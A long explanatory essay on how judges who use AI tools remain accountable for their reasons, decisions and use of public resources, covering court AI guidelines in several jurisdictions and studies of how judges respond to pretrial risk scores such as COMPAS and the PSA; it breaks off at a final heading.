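# How judges who use AI are held to account: their reasons, their decisions and their use of public resources

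## What judges answer for, and how they are held to it

Judicial accountability is the set of arrangements under which judges explain their decisions, higher courts correct those decisions, and other bodies examine whether judges and courts have used public money and the powers of office honestly. Most of these arrangements developed when judges read the papers, heard the parties and wrote the judgment themselves or with help from other people.

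Many judges now also get help from artificial intelligence (AI). Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, describes AI systems as fast becoming an important part of judicial decision-making worldwide. Court systems adopt some of these tools, but individual judges also often use AI ad hoc, as Satterthwaite (2025) notes in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, her report as United Nations Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. AI appeals to courts partly because of their workload. In *AI, Judges and Judgement*, Buckland, a former minister responsible for the courts of England and Wales, argues that AI can cut backlogs like that of the Crown Court, which tries serious crime and had more than 60,000 cases outstanding at the end of 2022.

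Texas Bar Practice, in *Responsible AI Use for Judges*, advises judges that they remain solely responsible for their decisions when AI assists them. How much that responsibility means in practice depends on who can question the judge and what they can find out.

### Answering as a relation

Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, use "accountability" to mean an obligation to inform an authority about one's conduct and to justify it. This sense is narrower than the everyday one, which often means little more than "responsibility", and it suits courts well. The authority, which scholars of public administration call a forum, supervises, asks questions and passes judgment. A complete claim that somebody is accountable therefore specifies who answers, to whom, about what, by what standard, through what process and with what consequence.

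A judge who refuses bail answers for that decision to the court that hears the defendant's appeal. At a hearing, the appeal judges read her reasons and the record, apply the standard in the bail statute, and may free the defendant. A newspaper that reports the refusal can also hold her to account, but it applies a looser standard, need not hear her side, and can do nothing worse than embarrass her.

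Novelli and colleagues add three necessary conditions for accountability. The person who answers must recognise the forum's authority to question her, she must be exposed to its questions, and the questioning must limit how she can use her power. A judge who publishes a memoir explaining her old cases meets none of these conditions, however candid the memoir.

### Three vocabularies

The Constitutional Reform Act 2005 removed the Lord Chancellor, a government minister, as head of the judiciary of England and Wales. Until then a minister had answered to Parliament for the whole justice system, and hardly anyone had asked what the judges answered for as a body. *The Accountability of the Judiciary* (2007) sets out the judiciary's own understanding, and takes its main distinction from the constitutional scholar Vernon Bogdanor. Sacrificial accountability means taking the blame for what goes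 wrong, and losing one's job if it is serious enough. Explanatory accountability means giving an account of one's stewardship, and the paper treats the duty to give reasons as a clear example. *The principles of judicial accountability*, an undated web page by the judiciary for general readers, compares sacrificial accountability to the fate of football managers and explains that judges face mainly the explanatory kind.

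Some sacrificial accountability remains. Parliament can still petition for the removal of a senior judge under the Act of Settlement of 1701, though the judges say it has not done so in modern times. Other judges have left office without formal removal. The 2007 paper mentions a small number of senior judges who resigned after public discussion of their conduct, which included delay in delivering judgment. *Developing mechanisms for judicial accountability in the UK* (Le Sueur, 2004) records that a judge retired in 1993 after an exchange of letters with the Lord Chancellor about the backlog at the Employment Appeal Tribunal. These cases concerned conduct or the pace of work, not the merits of a decision.

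Le Sueur, a public lawyer, sorts what judges answer for into four levels, which he calls probity, performance, process and content. Roughly, these cover honesty about money and interests, the amount and speed of a court's work, how the court does it, and the judgments themselves. He also separates a judge's personal accountability from the court's accountability as an institution, and formal mechanisms from informal ones such as scrutiny by journalists and academics.

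The American scholar Charles Geyh offers a third scheme, which McIntyre (2019) surveys beside Le Sueur's in *Mechanisms of Accountability*, a chapter of his book on the judicial function. In Geyh's scheme, institutional accountability concerns the performance of the judiciary as a body. Behavioural accountability concerns conduct, on or off the bench, that reflects badly on a judge's integrity, independence or impartiality. Decisional accountability provides a means to correct and discourage judicial error, and McIntyre equates it with Le Sueur's "content".

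The three forms of accountability that matter most when a judge uses AI are *explanatory*, a term from Bogdanor by way of the English judges, *decisional*, from Geyh, and *probity*, from Le Sueur. None of the three schemes contains all of them. The terms are not quite parallel, because "explanatory" describes how a judge answers while the other two describe what a judge answers for. They can also overlap, since a reasoned judgment both explains the decision to the public and is the main document examined in an appeal. This mismatch seems worth accepting, because AI can damage a judge's explanation while leaving the outcome of the case correct, and a scheme sorted only by what judges answer for would tend to hide that. Le Sueur's remaining levels fit fairly easily into these three forms, since an unfair process is usually a ground of appeal and speed is partly a question of how the court uses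 time that the public pays for.

Writers on AI in courts tend to use "accountability" more loosely, and its meaning varies between documents. *AI Decision-Making and the Courts* (Bell, Bennett Moses and colleagues, 2022), the best-known Australasian guide, discusses accountability as one core judicial value beside open justice, impartiality, procedural fairness, access to justice and efficiency. Neither its published summary nor the description of the 2026 update by Bell and colleagues divides accountability into forms, so on that evidence the three-part division does not come from the guide. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Principles to guide the safe use of AI in courts and tribunals* draws partly on the guide's values and sets out a single principle of "accountability and independence". The Commission's earlier chapter, *Principles for responsible and fair use of AI in courts and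 tribunals*, places accountability for processes and decisions under open justice.

| Form | Object | Audience | Mechanism | Possible consequence | What the audience must be able to see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory | The judge's grounds for the decision | The parties, the public, the press, other judges and lawyers | Public hearings and published reasons | Criticism, loss of confidence, material for an appeal | The grounds that in fact moved the judge |
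| Decisional | The outcome, and the findings of fact and law behind it | A higher court | Appeal and review | The higher court reverses or changes the decision, or sends the case back | The material before the judge, and what the judge made of it |
| Probity | Public money, time and equipment; freedom from improper interests | Auditors, ministers, the legislature, bodies that handle complaints about conduct | Accounts, audit, declarations of interest, complaints | Repayment, a reprimand, in the extreme case loss of office | What the court bought and at what price, who used it and for what, and who stood to gain |

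The consequences judges face differ in kind as well as severity. McIntyre follows Geyh in holding that the response to honest and competent mistakes should be "limited to the corrective and exclude the disciplinary or punitive". On this view, a judge who gets the law wrong in good faith may have the decision overturned but should not lose the job.

### What independence leaves room for

Judicial independence, the freedom of judges from outside pressure on their decisions, explains why the rows of the table differ so much. The English judges give an example from Scotland, where until 2000 temporary criminal judges held office for renewable twelve-month terms. Renewal was in effect up to the Lord Advocate, the minister who heads the prosecution service. A judge who wanted another year could feel pressure without being threatened, because the prosecutor would decide whether she got it. The Scottish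 courts recognised the problem in 1999, in *Starrs v Ruxton*.

According to the 2007 paper, judges should face no form of accountability that prejudices their core responsibility, the fair and impartial resolution of disputes. An auditor can ask what a court paid for software, or whether a judge holds shares in the company that sold it, without putting pressure on the outcome of a case. But a minister who asks why a judge believed one witness over another cannot avoid putting pressure on later cases, because other judges will hear the question too. McIntyre reads Le Sueur as making the same point, that people expect more independence in tasks closer to the core of judging, so accountability for the content of decisions is more controversial than accountability for probity.

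British practice mostly follows this line. Le Sueur (2013), in a chapter of *Accountability in the Contemporary Constitution*, quotes a junior minister who told Parliament in 2004 that judges were fully accountable for their decisions through appeals, and that the Lord Chancellor did not monitor appeals against individual judges. Judges gave oral evidence to parliamentary select committees on 38 occasions between 2006 and August 2012, but senior judges warn them in guidance not to discuss the merits of individual cases. Spending, by contrast, was disclosed in detail. The Ministry of Justice published each court's financial allocation and spending, and the bodies around the courts disclosed items as small as a £4.25 claim for meals by a member of the commission that selects judges.

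In England the Lord Chancellor answers for the resources of the courts. The judges point out that no public funds go directly to the judiciary, and that one cannot properly be accountable for something one is not responsible for. An English judge's personal probity is therefore narrower, and covers outside interests, the use of working time and the proper use of what the court provides. In the United States, Supreme Court justices appear before Congress about their own budget. Le Sueur watched a webcast of one such hearing in April 2003, and his notes record that the discussion turned to how the justices write. Justice Kennedy said he used a yellow pad when he got into trouble, and Justice Thomas replied that he did not own one. The exchange was harmless, but it suggests that a question about equipment can easily become a question about how judges reach and write their decisions.

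Judges also face a little outside accountability for the content of their judgments. Parliament can legislate to change the law that a judgment laid down. A House of Commons committee once examined the privacy judgments of a High Court judge, Mr Justice Eady, after a newspaper editor accused him of departing from precedent. It found that he had not, without hearing from him. Le Sueur's 2013 chapter concludes from cases like this that the strict separation found in orthodox accounts no longer matches what parliamentarians do. That seems an accurate description, but in these examples Parliament criticised a judgment or changed the law behind it, which falls far short of disciplining the judge.

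Lord Cooke of Thorndon, a New Zealand judge who also sat in the House of Lords, argued in 1992 that judicial accountability "has to be mainly a matter of self-policing", since otherwise there would be little point in entrusting some decisions to judges. Le Sueur classes this view with the "opponents", who see an accountable judge as a contradiction in terms. He contrasts them with "re-conceptualists", who think that courts already practise accountability without using the word, and with radicals, who want new mechanisms.

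Novelli and colleagues, who are not discussing judges, write, "To be accountable only to oneself means not being accountable at all." McIntyre's companion chapter, *Principles of Judicial Integrity and Accountability*, cites a more conciliatory argument that impartiality frees judges from answering to the wrong people or for the wrong ends, but not from answering altogether.

How far the two sides disagree depends on whether "self-policing" means that the judiciary polices itself or that each judge does. If it means the judiciary, Lord Cooke's view is compatible with a demanding system, because an appeal court is a real forum and the judge under appeal does not sit on it. If it means the individual judge, the reply succeeds, and AI strengthens it, because even a conscientious judge who polices the temptations she notices is poorly placed to police an unnoticed reliance on a machine.

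### Four terms from AI

A *risk score* is an estimate of how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. A program computes it by comparing facts about the person, such as age and earlier convictions, with past records of what happened to other people. The judge sees a number or a label such as "high". The score describes how often people with similar records reoffended or missed court, and doesn't establish what this person will do.

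*Generative AI* produces new content, including text, in response to a request, or "prompt". The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in Victoria's Courts and Tribunals* explains that such systems recognise patterns in huge amounts of data and predict statistically what the best response would be, and that their output may vary from one occasion to the next. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the kind judges are most likely to encounter.

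A *fabricated citation* is a reference to a case or a quotation that does not exist. Generative AI can produce one because it composes plausible text, including case names, years and page numbers. The result often looks exactly like a real reference, and a reader can detect it only by searching for the case.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checking one would otherwise do. It can affect diligent people who know the machine makes mistakes. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, apply the idea to public law, which governs decisions by public bodies, and observe that much automated decision-making remains out of sight. The remedy is *verification*, which means checking the output against the file, evidence or law it is supposed to report.

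### How the account can outlast the work

Forums cannot observe a judge's thinking, so they rely on what the judge produces. Novelli and colleagues quote a remark that applies here, that a report is often a mirror of direct monitoring and a surrogate for it. When a judgment sets out the evidence, deals with the losing side's arguments and applies the statute, readers infer that the judge did that work. The inference used to be fairly safe, because it was hard to write such a judgment without doing most of the work.

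AI loosens the connection between a judge's written reasons and her own work on the case. Suppose a judge uses a tool to summarise four hundred pages of evidence. She checks the summary less closely than she would have read the pages, because it is fluent and she is short of time. Her judgment then rests on the summary, but it still carries her name, gives reasons and cites the evidence. A higher court that reviews it in the usual way finds the reasons adequate. If the summary left out a witness and neither party notices, the court cannot detect the omission from the judgment alone.

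This differs from the "accountability gap" that worries many writers on AI, in which so many people and systems contribute to an outcome that nobody can be made to answer for it. When a judge uses AI, it is always clear that she must answer for the decision, but her answer carries less information than it appears to. She may also lose some of the discipline of giving reasons. Le Sueur has argued that giving reasons is partly self-regulation, since it confines and structures the official's discretion. A judge who edits reasons drafted by a machine gets some of that discipline, but probably less than one who has to find the reasons herself.

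Judges have never worked alone. They use clerks, lawyers' written arguments and the headnotes that law reporters add to published cases. Le Sueur mentions two books about the clerks of the US Supreme Court that shocked readers, which suggests that the public had pictured the justices doing more of the work themselves. He also cites an American case of 1906 in which Justice Brewer warned that a headnote is only the reporter's understanding of a decision, and that the headnote before him had misinterpreted one. Relying on someone else's summary was therefore already risky before AI, and the remedy then was also to check it.

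AI changes how much work a judge can hand over without anyone seeing, and what evidence remains for anyone who wants to check it. A clerk can remember what she did, and the reporter's headnote stays in print beside the decision it describes. A chatbot may answer the same prompt differently the next day, so unless the judge keeps the first answer, nobody can reliably reconstruct what she read.

Probity accountability weakens in a similar way, though here it relies on court statistics. These count a judgment as delivered whether it took the judge two days or twenty minutes. If the count rises after a court buys an AI tool, an auditor cannot tell from the count alone whether the judges saved time or skipped the reading.

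## Choosing which court work to give to an AI tool

A court can avoid some of these problems by deciding which tasks to give to AI before judges start using it. Possible tasks range from transcribing a hearing to recommending who should win. The table lists them roughly by how close they are to the decision.

| Task | What the judge can check it against | Form of accountability most exposed |
|---|---|---|
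| Transcription | The recording, and the memory of people in the room | Decisional: an appeal court relies on the transcript as the record |
| Search for cases or documents | The items found; a second search for items missed | Decisional: the judge may miss the law or evidence that matters |
| Summary | The documents | Decisional: a fact that the tool leaves out may never reach the judge |
| Translation | The original, if somebody in court reads both languages | Decisional: the judge may misunderstand a witness |
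| Drafting | Her own conclusions, if she reached them first | Explanatory: the reasons may not be the ones that moved her |
| Prediction, such as a risk score | Nothing about this person, because the event lies in the future | Explanatory and decisional: she can neither explain nor test the number |
| Proposed outcome | Her own decision, if she reaches it before she looks | Explanatory and decisional: she may write reasons to fit a result she did not choose |

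Probity accountability applies to every row, because each tool costs money and most come from outside suppliers. A court can waste as much money on a bad transcription system as on a bad prediction system.

The safety of a task also depends on whether the judge can check the output, so the order of the rows does not settle which tasks are safe. A judge who cannot read Tamil cannot check a translation from Tamil, although translating is a long way from deciding. Drafting is much closer to the decision, but a judge can sometimes check a draft at a glance. In 2023 Sir Colin Birss, an English appeal judge, used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) quotes him explaining that he already knew the answer and "could recognise an answer as being acceptable".

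### Comparing the output with the input

*AI Accountability in Judicial Proceedings* (Contini, Ontanu and Velicogna, 2024) bases a test for courts on this ability to check. It uses actor-network theory, an approach from sociology that studies what people, rules and machines each do as parts of one system. When a tool takes over a task, the person who uses it is still accountable for the result. This causes little trouble with older court software, because somebody can usually trace an error to the design, a technical fault or a human mistake. With AI, that is often impossible. The paper concludes that a court can tolerate such a tool where judges can control its outputs by checking that they correspond to the inputs. Where judges cannot do this, they alone are accountable for the results, because the tool cannot be held accountable.

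Dictation is an easy task to give to an AI tool because the judge can check the result. Nobody in the courtroom can inspect how the software turns speech into text, but the judge can compare the words on the screen with the words she spoke, and the text has no legal effect until she validates it, for instance by signing. In many Italian courts, judges dictate the minutes during the hearing while the lawyers and parties follow on a second screen, point out errors and ask for changes. Contini and colleagues think this leaves no room for later disputes about what the record contains, so an opaque tool can even make a hearing more accountable.

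Legal analytics, software that extracts and compares information from large numbers of judgments, is a harder case. Sentenze Web, the database of Italy's Court of Cassation, lets users filter decisions by subject, type, chamber and year. The court classifies the decisions by known criteria, so it can be held responsible for any gaps, while users are responsible for their own searches. Smart Sentencing, a German research project, by contrast, analyses criminal judgments to show how courts punish similar offences. Its software, trained on judgments that researchers labelled, proposes a classification for each new one. A judge who uploads a judgment is meant to check the proposal and correct it if necessary, which should take a few minutes.

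That check covers only part of what the judge relies on. When she later looks for comparable sentences, she can read the cases the system returns, but she cannot see why it selected them, and its behaviour changes as judges add more decisions. The paper also warns that busy judges may approve classifications without checking them. It suggests that whole sections of a court check the classifications together and that an outside body certify the system, but concedes that these measures make the system more expensive and less efficient.

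Predictive systems fail the test. COMPAS, an American system, combines criminal records with answers to a questionnaire and compares the resulting profile with groups of past offenders. A judge may know every answer and still be unable to see how they produced the score, because the company that sells COMPAS supplies the formula and its weights. RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, rates prisoners on up to 43 items to inform decisions such as parole. Prisoners often do not know that staff are assessing them. Staff must justify overriding a rating but not accepting one, and they change fewer than 5% of ratings.

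Contini and colleagues read that last figure as a sign of the algorithm's influence, but it could also mean that staff mostly agree with the ratings. Requiring staff to justify only their disagreements is a fault in either case, because it makes agreeing easier.

None of this is unique to AI. Researchers at the company behind COMPAS state that it uses ordinary statistics and no machine learning. Finnish judges have guidelines for drunk driving that score factors such as alcohol concentration, earlier offences and age to produce a recommended sentence. Some judges worried that these would limit their discretion, but judges wrote the guidelines, update them in open discussion and know what they are for.

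The study is thin as evidence because it rests on a handful of systems. Its search of European surveys found no suitable predictive tool, so it relied on an American system and a prison one. The test does not depend on these examples, though, and seems right within its limits. One objection is that judges have always relied on opinions they cannot check, such as a pathologist's, but the parties can cross-examine a pathologist, which nobody can do with a score.

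A more serious difficulty is that the test depends only on whether a judge can check the tool's output. A judge can compare a two-page summary with all the evidence behind it, but if she does that properly, she saves no time. Speech-to-text passes the test largely because checking it takes almost no time. To be usable, the test must also take into account how long the check takes and whether a judge with a full list of hearings would do it.

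### What judges use AI for

The best figures on judges' use of AI come from the United States. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a stratified random sample of 502 of the 1,738 federal judges by email, and 112 replied (22.3%). Of these, 61.6% use at least one AI tool in their judicial work (Practice Source, *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work*). Only 22.4% do so weekly or daily, and judges and their staff use the tools most often for legal research (Bloomberg Government, *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*). The survey covered six general-purpose language models and six legal products, and judges were more likely to use the legal products (ABA Journal, *AI use by federal judges is broad but infrequent, new study shows*).

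The survey sampled judges at random, which guards against one kind of bias, but nearly four in five did not reply. The 61.6% amounts to about 69 people. If none of the judges who didn't reply used AI, the share in the whole sample would be about 14%, and if all of them did, it would be about 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but judges enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to reply, and those uneasy about their own use of it less likely. Only six appellate judges replied, too few to support any claim about appeal courts.

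Individual judges also set different rules for their staff. In a survey of federal judges that Law360 reported in *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*, one in three respondents permit and even encourage AI in their chambers, 20% formally prohibit it and nearly 18% discourage it. Whether AI is used in a litigant's case may therefore depend on which judge hears it.

Figures for other countries are weaker. Contini and colleagues describe uptake in European courts as low, but they rely on replies to a Council of Europe questionnaire from 2023, which is old for such a fast-changing technology. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* describes a study that asked twelve judges in the United Kingdom about opportunities for using AI, not about their own use of it. The judges hoped AI would help with legal research and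 summaries, but did not yet trust it to do either reliably.

### What the rules allow

The rules agree that judges must make the decisions themselves, but differ on which tasks they may give to AI. The Victorian Law Reform Commission, which advises the Australian state of Victoria on law reform, delivered its report in October 2025, and the report was tabled on 3 February 2026. It recommends that guidelines prohibit the use of AI for judicial decision-making and make clear that the prohibition does not cover supportive uses. Under its suggested wording, judges "must not delegate their decision-making authority to AI" and must continue to "turn their minds to the evidence and submissions before them". The Commission advised against a list of permitted uses because any list would soon be out of date.

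The Supreme Court of Victoria departed from this advice in two ways when it issued *The Use of Artificial Intelligence by Judicial Officers* (2026) on 14 May. It listed permitted uses, including chronologies, summaries and proofreading. Where the Commission had written "AI", the court wrote "Judicial Officers must not use GenAI for judicial decision-making". A conventional risk score generates no text, so this rule doesn't seem to cover it, though judges may use only court-approved tools for work on cases.

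In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (8 October 2025) treats summarising as potentially useful and legal research as "not recommended". Judges "must always read the underlying documents". On 9 October 2026, the Judiciary's senior judges added a *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* to guide the adoption of tools across the system. According to Legal Cheek, AI must not "determine the outcome of a case or displace judicial reasoning, analysis or discretion", and the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work. A central steering group handles all oversight of the development, piloting and deployment of tools.

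The Victorian Law Reform Commission also collected rules and guidance from other countries and UNESCO. In Canada, "no judge is permitted to delegate decision-making authority" to a clerk, an assistant or a computer program. Brazil's rules require human supervision, and judges may use AI "as support, but the final decision will remain their responsibility". UNESCO's draft guidelines, revised in May 2025, focus more on what judges do with the output. Under these guidelines, judges should verify it, take responsibility for it and give the parties a chance to contest decisions that AI supported.

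The same task can be allowed in one court system and not in another. New South Wales, whose chief justice issued guidelines in November 2024, is the strictest of the three systems compared here.

| Task | Supreme Court of Victoria | England and Wales | New South Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising case materials | Allowed, but no substitute for reading | Potentially useful, but judges must still read the documents | Barred for analysing evidence before giving reasons |
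| Legal research | Allowed as an aid | Not recommended, except as a reminder of familiar material | Allowed for secondary research, with verification |
| Proofreading a judgment | Allowed | Not listed | Barred |

The EU's AI Act of 2024 permits AI in courts but classes most of it as "high-risk", which brings duties on testing, registration and human oversight. The class covers tools that help judges in "researching and interpreting facts and the law" and in applying the law to the facts. It excludes purely ancillary work, such as anonymising judgments. The task for which American judges most often use AI would therefore be high-risk in the EU.

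Contini and colleagues expected these duties to apply from the second half of 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has since moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date should apply to courts, because they appear in the Act's own list of high-risk uses. Even then, outside assessors will check a system across many cases, as Contini and colleagues point out, and a judge deciding one defendant's case will still have to trust them.

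### Support and decision

Most of these rules distinguish between supporting a decision and making it, for good reason. The distinction keeps every decision attributable to a person, which the Victorian Law Reform Commission considers necessary. It also fits how judges already work. The Canadian guidelines note that asking a colleague about a legal point, having an assistant proofread a draft or dictating to a machine is not judicial decision-making. Without some such distinction, a court would have to either ban spell-checkers or allow software to decide cases.

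The line also preserves the discipline of having to give reasons. In *DPP v Harika*, a Victorian case the Commission quotes, Justice Gillard held that the duty to state reasons "focuses the mind on the issues".

In evidence to the Commission, before it issued its own guidelines, the Supreme Court of Victoria opposed any restriction on AI that merely supports decisions, and any duty to disclose it. It argued that a court's reasons "stand on their own" and that an appeal can correct their errors. This is probably the best argument against such rules, but it depends on the errors being visible in the reasons.

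In an invented case, a landlord asks a court to evict a tenant over £2,400 of unpaid rent, which is half the rent for six months. The tenant, who has no lawyer, files 180 pages of photographs, messages and bank statements. They include an email in which the landlord's agent agrees to take half rent for those six months while builders occupy two of the rooms. The judge uses an AI tool to summarise the file. The summary mentions that the tenant paid half rent from March to August, complains of building work and says she could not afford more, but it omits the email.

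Every sentence of the summary is true, and the judge can find support for each one in the file. She rules correctly that disturbance from building work does not by itself excuse the arrears, and orders the tenant out. But the summary left out the email, which might have shown that the tenant owed nothing. The judge made the decision, wrote the reasons and followed a rule that allows summaries as support, yet the outcome depended on which facts the tool included. Her reasons show no error, so an appeal would help only if the tenant knew enough to point to the email. Real cases of this kind would be hard to find, because only someone who had read the whole file would notice the omission.

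The example also shows a gap in the test of comparing output with input. A judge who checks the summary against the file catches false statements, but finding omissions requires reading the file itself. The English and Victorian rules deal with this by requiring judges to read the documents anyway. That requirement is sound, but it loses much of the time a summary was meant to save. A summary can still help judges find their way around a file, which is useful but modest.

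This makes one of the Commission's classifications look doubtful. The Commission would let a judge use AI to produce summaries, but thinks the prohibition may cover AI assistants that check her drafts and comment on them. It worries that comments come closer to her judgment, and they might indeed steer her. But she can check each comment against the file and the draft she wrote, whereas she can't check a fact that a summary left out and that she never saw.

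The distinction is still useful as an outer limit, since no judge should ask a tool who ought to win, but it works badly for sorting other tasks. The Victorian Law Reform Commission partly acknowledges this in its general principles, which call for the people affected to be told when AI is used to "make or materially influence" a decision. Influence is the harder category, and a tool can influence a decision without anyone intending it.

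### A procedure for choosing

A court could put the following questions to each proposed use, before it looks at products.

1. What exactly is the task, and what material goes in? "Help judges with civil cases" is too vague to assess. "List the dated events in the parties' documents, with a page number for each" is precise enough.
2. Could an error or an omission change the outcome of a case or the reasons for it? If not, as with booking rooms, the court need only consider cost, security and confidentiality.
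3. Can the judge compare the output with the input in both directions, and how long does it take? The court should time a judge doing it. If the check takes as long as the task, judges will save time only by skipping it, and the court should not count on the saving.
4. If the judge cannot make the comparison, can somebody else make it in the individual case, such as the parties, an interpreter or a colleague? If nobody can, the court should refuse the tool.
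5. How does the tool perform on finished cases, where the court already knows which facts mattered? The test should count omissions as well as false statements.
6. Who approves the use, for which task, and until when? Approval for chronologies should not stretch to drafting because the same product happens to do both.

Dictation with a second screen passes easily, and a chronology with page numbers passes if the judge also reads the documents. A risk score fails at the fourth question, because nobody can check a forecast about one person before the event. Some courts still use risk scores, and their judges have to decide what to do with a number they cannot verify.

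## Deciding with a risk score in the file

In Kentucky, judges set bail by telephone. Within 24 hours of a defendant's booking, an officer of the court's pretrial service interviews him, works out a risk score and calls a judge. The judge hears about the alleged offence and the defendant's record, and decides in a few minutes. She can release him without asking for money ("lenient bail") or require a deposit. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested there in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which he could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

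### How the score reaches the judge

From March 2011 to mid-2013, Kentucky's officers used a sheet of twelve yes-or-no questions, each worth a fixed number of points. For example, a man arrested while another charge was pending scored seven points. If he had also failed to appear in court before, had earlier misdemeanour convictions and had a history of drug abuse, he scored two more for each. His total was then 13, which the sheet labelled "moderate". An earlier felony conviction would have added one point and made him "high". The officer told the judge the label but not the total, so the judge could not know that the man was one point short of "high".

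In June 2011 a state law began recommending that judges set lenient bail for everyone labelled low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people labelled high risk. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough, according to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025).

Judges receive the results of other tools in different forms. The table compares Kentucky's tool with two from Wisconsin: the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which Dane County tested at bail hearings, and the COMPAS report, which judges there receive before sentencing.

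| | Kentucky, 2011–13 | PSA, Dane County | COMPAS, Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Twelve questions, mostly about criminal history | Nine factors, covering criminal history and age | The criminal file and an interview |
| How it becomes a score | Points, added up | Points, added up | A trade secret |
| What the judge sees | A label and, from June 2011, a recommendation | Three scores and a recommendation | Three bars on a scale of one to ten |
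| How she departs from it | A few words of reason | She decides otherwise | She decides otherwise |

### What the score measures

A risk score describes groups, so it can produce odd results for individuals. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin quoted a warning from the state's corrections department that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision will score medium or high for violence, even if he has never committed a violent offence.

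The predictions are moderately accurate. On the usual measure, guessing achieves 0.5, and a value of 0.70 means that a randomly chosen person who reoffended will have a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not about seven times in ten. A 2010 Californian study found that the COMPAS scale for general reoffending reached 0.70, the conventional standard, while the scale for violence fell short of it.

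Unlike a prediction, a recommendation includes a choice about how much risk to accept. Before Kentucky's law, judges gave lenient bail in about a third of cases. The law recommended it for the 90% of cases labelled low or moderate risk. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching the judges' existing practice would have been 4 points instead of 14. Either cut-off was compatible with the same predictions, and the legislature chose the one that would keep fewer people in jail.

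A judge can therefore disagree with a recommendation in two ways. She may know something about the defendant that the sheet leaves out, which is a disagreement about facts that an appeal court can examine. Or she may accept the prediction but set a different threshold for acting on it, which is a disagreement with the legislature or the county about policy. If she gives only "flight risk" as her reason, she could mean either.

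### How far judges follow it

The best evidence on deference comes from an experiment in Dane County. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes it as the first real-world field experiment of its kind. Researchers calculated the PSA in every case but showed it to the judge only in a random selection of cases. At the hearings, the judge either requires cash bail or releases the person on a "signature bond", which needs no deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data from 1,891 cases.

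| | PSA not shown | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| PSA recommended cash bail, judge chose signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA recommended signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Showing the judge the PSA's recommendation raised agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect probably lies between about 2 and 10 points. Even then, the judge went against the recommendation in a quarter of cases. Some decisions shifted towards cash bail and others away from it, and the two nearly cancelled out. The judge required cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the PSA and 25.6% with it, so monitoring only the county's bail rate would have missed the tool's effect.

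The judge's decisions did not become more accurate. Accuracy is hard to measure here, because when a defendant stays in jail nobody learns whether he would have come to court. Random assignment solves part of the problem, because the two groups of cases should contain about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Researchers can observe how many of those people the judge released in each group. If she released more of them in one group, she must have required cash bail from correspondingly fewer. The researchers can therefore calculate the difference between the two groups' error rates without knowing either rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference. They also estimated that the PSA alone would have made more mistakes than the judge did on missed court dates and on new violent crime, mostly by recommending cash bail for people who did not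 need it.

The trial covers one county, and its figures are interim. It also leaves out the other conditions a judge can attach to release, such as monitoring or drug testing, so a judge who used the PSA mainly to set those would appear to have ignored it. The trial is still much stronger evidence than a comparison of courts with and without a tool, because chance alone decided which cases came with a score.

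Kentucky's reform had a larger effect at first. In the months after the law took effect, the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson that The Intercept (2020) reports. By the start of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said.

The pattern was similar in Virginia, where judges receive risk scores when they sentence people for felonies. In a 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac found that people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones, but that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. In the published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), they found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Judges departed from the recommendations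 in systematic ways, which Stevenson and Doleac interpret as a sign that the judges were pursuing other aims as well as preventing crime. This is reasonable, since punishment has purposes unrelated to the risk of reoffending. A court therefore cannot treat every departure as a mistake.

Judges in Harris County, Texas, departed even more often, rejecting the pretrial department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time, according to a federal judge's finding cited in *Judging Risk*, an article on how judges use these tools. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising research on judges who resist such tools, notes that adherence varies widely between judges and between types of defendant, and that Kentucky's tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release. Even a tool that treats defendants of different races alike can widen a disparity if judges override it more often for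 one group.

Dyevre (2026) reviews this literature in *Man and Machine* and concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The studies do not support the idea that judges do whatever the machine recommends. The prison staff in Catalonia, who rarely change a rating, look unusual compared with American judges. These studies all concern numbers and labels, and judges may respond differently to a fluent summary or draft.

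But even a modest average effect of five points means that many people in a busy court got a different decision because of the score. The average is not enough to hold judges to account, because it doesn't show who those people were or why the judge changed course.

### Whom a mistake costs

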